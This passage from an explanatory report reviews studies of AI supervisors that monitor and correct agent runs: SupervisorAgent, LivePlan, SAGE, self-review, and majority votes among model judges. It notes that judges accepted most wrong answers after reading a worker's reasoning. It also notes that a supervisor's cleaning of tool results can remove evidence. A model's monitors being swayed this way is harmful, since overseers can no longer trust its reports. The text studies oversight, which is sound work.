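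### Rerunning with one step changed

A more direct check is to replay the run with the suspected step changed. Doctors can rarely do this with a patient. They come closest when they stop a drug, see whether a rash clears, and then give the drug again, but this works only if the rash comes and goes with the drug and the drug is safe to repeat.

Canale and Soulis's placebo reruns make the comparison fair, but five runs of each version are enough to detect only a large effect, and chance could easily affect the result.

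Suppose a correction does nothing and the worker succeeds 30% of the time either way. With five runs of each version, the corrected version will succeed at least two more times than the original about 15% of the time. A supervisor that tries three useless corrections has a 38% chance of seeing at least one such result. With 20 runs of each version, a gap in success rates at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A supervisor could save money by testing every correction a few times, then running more tests of only the most promising one and basing the final comparison on those new runs.

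A successful rerun shows that the change was enough to make the run succeed, but not that the original step was at fault. Suppose a worker misreads a price early on, and the supervisor replaces a later, harmless search with one that happens to return the correct price. The run now succeeds, and the supervisor wrongly blames the search. To avoid this, the supervisor should choose a replacement that corrects the suspected error and adds nothing the worker could not have known at that step.

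### A supervisor that mainly saves money

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, tested a separate supervisor called SupervisorAgent. It uses simple rules to detect explicit errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool results in a team of agents. When a rule detects one of these, a language model reads the recent history and chooses a response. It can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace a tool result with a cleaned version, or send another agent to verify a fact.

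The main test used GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web searches and other tools. The workers and the supervisor all ran on GPT-4.1, so the supervised team had no stronger model to rely on. Accuracy was 50.9% with or without the supervisor. The supervised team solved two more of the hardest questions and two fewer of the medium ones. It also used 29.7% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and operators pay for, even counting those the supervisor used.

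This is a useful result for anyone paying the bill, but it is a null result for diagnosis. Lin and colleagues argue that two of the supervisor's functions, correcting errors and giving guidance, are necessary for accuracy. They base this on an experiment that switched off one function at a time:

| | Accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.9% |
| Full supervisor | 50.9% |
| Without error correction | 47.9% |
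| Without guidance | 48.5% |
| Without cleaning tool results | 49.7% |

The largest drop is five questions out of 165, which could easily be due to chance. The team also did just as well with no supervisor. If error correction really raised accuracy by three percentage points, the supervisor's other functions must have lowered it by about as much.

Cleaning tool results produced much of the saving. Without it, token use fell by 16.0% instead of 29.7%. But cleaning can remove evidence. With the supervisor, scores fell slightly on MBPP, a set of programming problems (from 85.7% to 84.4%), and on DROP, a reading test (from 81.1% to 79.8%). Lin and colleagues suggest that the supervisor sometimes compressed too much. They also found that apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that text had been cut off, helps agents decide what to do next. Operators of such a supervisor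 should keep the original tool results, because whoever later diagnoses a failure may need what the supervisor removed.

Lin and colleagues report an even larger saving, about 50%, on the 30 questions that used the most tokens. That figure is less impressive if they picked the questions by how many tokens the unsupervised team had used. An agent that happened to use many tokens on a question once will probably use fewer next time, with or without a supervisor.

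### Fixed rules before advice

Liu and colleagues found that coding agents solved more tasks with their supervisor, LivePlan, which checks each step against fixed rules and consults a stronger model only when a step breaks one. They compared LivePlan with simpler versions and with SAGE, an existing method in which the stronger model reads a finished run, writes a new plan and has the agent start again.

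The table includes only tasks on which two unaided runs had the same outcome, which reduces the effect of chance. The numbers of solved tasks are calculated from the published percentages.

| | DeepSeek-V3 (222 tasks) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (213 tasks) | MiniMax-M2.5 (234 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | 44 | 19 | 124 |
| New plan after a finished run (SAGE) | 37 | 25 | 117 |
| Rules with ready-made messages | 45 | 27 | 124 |
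| Advice every five steps | 53 | 39 | 127 |
| Rules, then advice (LivePlan) | 60 | 40 | 132 |

The version with ready-made messages best tests the rules alone, because it does not use a stronger model. It solved one more task than the unaided worker when the worker was DeepSeek-V3, eight more with Gemini and no more with MiniMax. Most of LivePlan's benefit therefore depended on the stronger model's advice. Using rules to time that advice, instead of giving it every five steps, added seven, one and five solved tasks respectively.

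DeepSeek-V3 also took 30 steps on average under LivePlan, up from 16, so part of its gain may come from working longer. The other two workers took no more steps than before.

With advice every five steps, each worker failed 11 to 17 tasks that it had solved alone, compared with 2 to 7 under LivePlan. Two unaided runs of the same worker also had different outcomes on 30 to 51 tasks, depending on the model. On average, half of those tasks, or 15 to 26, would be solved in the first run and failed in the second. Workers given regular advice therefore failed no more of the tasks they had solved alone than they would have in a second unaided run. Workers under LivePlan failed fewer, perhaps because its rules stop a worker from submitting a patch it has not checked.

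The same variation affects the main results. Liu and colleagues report gains of 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 percentage points over a worker alone across all the tasks. The gains would be about 9.5, 11.5 and 5.3 points if measured against the average of the two unaided runs. These gains are still worthwhile, but a study that reruns agents should report how often outcomes change between identical runs.

LivePlan called the advisor in 83% to 94% of runs, so the rules are better at choosing when to give advice than at identifying failing runs. The timing of advice can matter. In one run with advice every five steps, the worker had just opened the file containing the bug when the advisor wrongly concluded that it had not found the right place. The worker kept exploring for another five steps and had already decided to stop by the time the advisor suggested a patch.

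A worker may fail a task even when its advisor's diagnosis is correct. In one task that MiniMax-M2.5 had solved alone, the advisor identified all five parts of the repair. The worker followed some of the advice, later reversed one of its own correct changes, and submitted an incomplete patch. Operators should therefore score a supervisor's diagnoses separately from the worker's final result.

### Reviewing again without new evidence

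SAGE is a good test of whether rereading a finished run helps. Its reviewer was a stronger model than the worker, but received neither the run's outcome nor new test results. On the tasks with stable outcomes, two of the three workers each solved seven fewer tasks with the reviewer's new plans, and the third solved six more. In one case, the plan included adding code to a file that did not exist. The worker had solved the task the first time, but with this plan it spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch.

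A model that reviews its own work has an even harder job, because it has neither new evidence nor greater ability. In Song's study, for example, a second review in the original session found fewer planted errors than a single review. By Bayes' rule, rereading the same trace should not change a conclusion that already accounted for all of it. A second review can help only if the model missed something or weighed it badly the first time.

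Models sometimes overlook errors they are able to recognise, as Tsui's experiment with the word "Wait" showed, so a prompt to look again can sometimes help. But such a prompt can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and an agent that finds a problem may still not act on it.

New information can greatly improve diagnosis. SAMI, an agent by Kim and colleagues that introduces students to one another, located the fault in 15 of 20 cases when the complaints were short, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary test with more detailed complaints, such as "It's Machine Learning for Trading, not just Machine Learning", it succeeded in all 20. The longer complaint nearly states the diagnosis, and the study didn't compare SAMI with any other system. But the agent and the faults were the same in both tests, so the extra detail probably explains the improvement.

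An operator with money for a second review should therefore consider spending it on a new test instead. If the supervisor must review its own diagnosis, the operator can require it to name a file it has not opened or a test it has not run, and to open that file or run that test before changing its answer.

### When several models agree

Independent opinions improve human diagnosis because people tend to make different mistakes, so copies of one model should help less. In Nori and colleagues' study, combining several o3 panels reduced wrong diagnoses by about a fifth, from 18.1% to 14.5%. In Barnett and colleagues' study, adding a second person removed about a third of the errors. The comparison is rough because the cases and scoring differed.

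Using models from different developers is a sensible precaution, but they can still make the same mistakes. In one of Braitsch and colleagues' blood cancer cases, most of the models that began with the correct diagnosis later lost marks, typically for leaving out the same kind of detail. A vote among those models would probably have left out that detail too.

Tu and colleagues' results show how far a vote can fail. Their three judges came from three developers. After reading DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, they accepted 91%, 87% and 63% of its wrong answers. Each wrong answer therefore received an average of 2.41 votes out of three. If $x$ is the share that won a majority, then those answers received at most three votes each and the rest at most one:

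$$2.41 \le 3x + (1-x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad x \ge 0.705.$$

When the judges saw the worker's reasoning, a majority vote of the three would have accepted at least 70% of the wrong answers, however their errors overlapped. When they saw the answers without the reasoning, they accepted 23%, 17% and 12% of the wrong ones, so a majority vote could have accepted at most 26%. Hiding the reasoning would have prevented more wrong answers from being accepted than adding two judges who had read it.

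The more often two supervisors make the same wrong diagnosis, the less weight an operator should give to their agreement. Suppose each supervisor is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. If they give the same wrong diagnosis in a tenth of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong diagnosis in 1.6% of all cases, and a diagnosis they agree on is right about 96% of the time.

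Suppose the two supervisors find the same cases difficult. Both are right in 50% of cases and both are wrong in 30%, and when both are wrong, they name the same wrong cause half the time. A diagnosis they agree on is then right only 77% of the time. That is still much better than either supervisor alone, but the diagnosis may not be reliable enough to act on without another check.

An operator can test whether two AI supervisors make the same mistakes by running both on failures with known causes and counting how often they agree on a wrong cause. The test set should include natural failures as well as planted ones, because models that all catch a planted error may still all miss some of the errors that workers really make.
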